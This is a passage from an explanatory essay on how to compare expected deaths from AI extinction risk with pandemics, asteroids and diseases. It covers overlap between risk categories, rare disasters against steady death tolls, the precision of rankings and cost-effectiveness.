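The AI row's overlap with the other rows depends on how researchers built them. The estimate of 2.5 million expected pandemic deaths excludes engineered viruses and laboratory leaks, so it hardly overlaps with the AI row. Forecasts of nuclear war or of all pandemics might overlap with it a great deal. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 panel, some forecasters thought AI was becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that a catastrophe without it was hard to imagine. Others saw the main non-AI routes as substantial risks in their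 own right. On the first view, a separate row for nuclear war would mostly count the same deaths as the AI row.

Asteroids raise the same question, since Boslough pointed out that the largest impacts would kill mainly by changing the climate. The cleanest solution is to start with a forecast for all catastrophes and divide it among the causes. For rapid AI progress, the panel gave a 15% chance of any catastrophe and a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe, which leaves about 5% for everything else. Adding the two forecasts would count the AI risk twice and give 25%.

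### One event against a steady toll

Two causes with the same average annual deaths can do different harm. Pneumonia kills about 2.5 million people every year, and hospitals plan for it. Pandemics with the same average toll kill almost nobody in most years and tens of millions in a few. Madhav and colleagues argue that these spikes do more economic damage, so governments should plan for them at least as seriously as for a steady disease with the same toll. COVID-19 supports this. WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, compared with 5.42 million reported COVID-19 deaths. Most of the difference was probably unreported COVID-19 deaths, but some people died because health systems were overloaded.

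By this argument, an average understates the harm from rare disasters. Extinction would overload hospitals only briefly, but there would be no survivors to recover.

On the other hand, the expected deaths may never occur. In the reference case, if a government spends money for a century on preventing AI extinction, there is a 90% chance that extinction would not have happened anyway. People who distrust very small probabilities may prefer to save lives that they know are at risk.

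Engineers already plan for events this rare. According to Madhav and colleagues, bridge designers often use the wind load that has a 2% chance of occurring in any year, while builders of high-risk levees may plan for a flood with a 0.1% chance because a failure would be catastrophic. The reference case's hazard is also about 0.1% a year. These examples support taking such a probability seriously, but they don't show that a 0.1% chance of 8.3 billion deaths is exactly as bad as 8.3 million certain deaths. That depends on a person's attitude to risk.

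The average is less misleading when the probability and death toll appear beside it, so Madhav and colleagues also report probabilities over 5, 10 and 25 years. In the reference case, the entry would be 8.7 million expected deaths this year, from a 0.1% chance of 8.3 billion deaths. The chance over 25 years is 2.6%.

### How precise a rank can be

Asteroid rates are estimated from telescope surveys, craters and fireballs, while AI probabilities are based on judgement. The asteroid figure is still uncertain, and Boslough calls the 91 deaths a year an upper bound because the best estimate of the catastrophe threshold was 3 km rather than 1.5 km, which would roughly halve the figure. But any number between 8 and 35,999 would leave asteroids between sharks and earthquakes, so this uncertainty doesn't affect their rank. The AI forecasts range from 0.4 million to 87 million deaths a year, which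 includes the death tolls of nearly every major disease. A rank such as "4th" therefore applies only to one group's median, and a range of ranks describes the evidence better.

### What a burden figure leaves out

A burden figure measures the size of a problem, not how much anyone can do about it. For example, pstblog notes that its own table contains no estimates of cost-effectiveness.

Asteroids rank almost last in the National Research Council's table, yet searching for them cut expected deaths from impacts by more than 900 a year, or over 90%. The committee described the costs, excluding advanced ways of deflecting an asteroid, as almost vanishingly small compared with the rest of the US federal budget. Finding asteroids that will miss saves no one, but it shows that they don't need to be deflected, and searching would give decades of warning if one were on course to hit. Tobacco's toll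 is about 55,000 times the asteroid figure, but that ratio alone is not enough to judge where the next million dollars would do more good.

Suppose a malaria programme prevents 2% of malaria's 55 million DALYs in a year, or 1.1 million. To prevent as many expected DALYs, the same money spent on AI safety would have to remove 0.23% of one year's expected burden from AI extinction in the reference case, or 4.8% at the superforecasters' probability. GBD has no data on whether either reduction is possible.
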